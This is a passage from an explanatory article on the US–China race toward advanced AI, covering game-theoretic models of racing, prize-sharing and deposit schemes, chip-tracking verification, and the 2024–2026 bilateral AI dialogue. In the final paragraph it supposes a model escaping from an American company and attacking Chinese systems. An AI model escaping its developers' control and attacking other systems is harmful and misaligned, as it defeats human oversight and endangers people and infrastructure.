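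The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system if the leader waits. A leader with a year's advantage can use that time to make the rival's system less dangerous. Suppose the United States holds back and publishes its safety research, and by the time China deploys, the chance of catastrophe has fallen from 50% to 40%. With a *D* of 2,000, letting China go first is worth −800, which is better than the −960 from racing. With a *D* of 200, it is worth −80, which is still worse than racing. The best choice now depends on the size of the catastrophe, and slowing down makes people safer.

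The result also depends on the winner taking everything. Trump made the same assumption in November when he said "Whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" for "super intelligence", his preferred term. But if rivals can match a new model within months, the winner's advantage may be small. People who want to race reply that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that a few months' lead becomes decisive. That forecast may be right, but the argument for racing is much weaker without it.

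Tan proposes sharing the prize, for example through a treaty that gives the loser part of the profits. In the example with a *D* of 200, the loser's share would have to be about 48% for each country to wait as long as a planner who cared about both countries would want. The United States and China are unlikely to agree to share that much.

Tan also proposes making developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the damage to each country, which he accepts is impossible for extinction. A smaller deposit would still discourage unsafe deployment. A government could impose this on its own companies, but nobody could collect the money from a rival government.

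The race gets worse when a country believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If the United States thinks its system has a 50% chance of being safe and China's has 40%, going first seems to reduce its expected loss by a tenth of *D*, the harm from a catastrophe. The larger that harm, the more reason it has to hurry. China may likewise believe that its own system is safer.

Tan also expects that a limited disaster would slow the race only if it led to new liability rules or prize-sharing. In the RAND version, such a disaster could slow the race by convincing both countries that the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

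### Rules that reach beyond the border

A country can also influence foreign companies through its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese companies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that European law didn't apply to it. But people could still download its models. Controlling market access works best for commercial products and has very little effect on secret projects or systems that a company uses only internally.

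A domestic law can also make an international offer more credible, because a government without the power to stop its own companies can't convincingly promise to do so. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Other countries don't always follow, though. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, the EU offered to raise its planned emissions cut from 20% to 30% if other rich countries made comparable commitments. It judged that they hadn't and kept the 20% target.

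Congress could reduce the risk of slowing down alone by passing a pause that starts only when China accepts equivalent limits. China would then know what it could get in return. But if the danger came before China agreed, the pause would not have started.

### Checking instead of trusting

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 countries signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. An AI agreement without verification could fail in the same way.

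Large training runs are easier to detect than germ laboratories. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, and inspectors could look for data centers of that size. They could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers. The Chip Security Act, another bill Congress is considering, would require location tracking for advanced chips.

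None of this reveals what a chip is computing. A country could claim it was serving customers while training a forbidden model, or spread the work over many smaller sites. Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips it needed to hide. Inspectors would therefore also need access to companies' records and staff, which neither government would grant easily. If export controls push China to make its own chips, tracking built into American ones will also miss much of China's computing power.

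Tan thinks reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to race while neither country was close to AGI, because a leader that knew its rival was far behind could take the time to be careful. But the country behind could also learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, and might be tempted to deploy an unsafe system. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

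American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They planned the next exchange for November.

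On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

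After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

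Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. By early December, neither country had publicly accepted a limit on developing advanced AI, and the press had reported no separate session of the dialogue in November.

The incident channel could still be useful. If a model escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese systems, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
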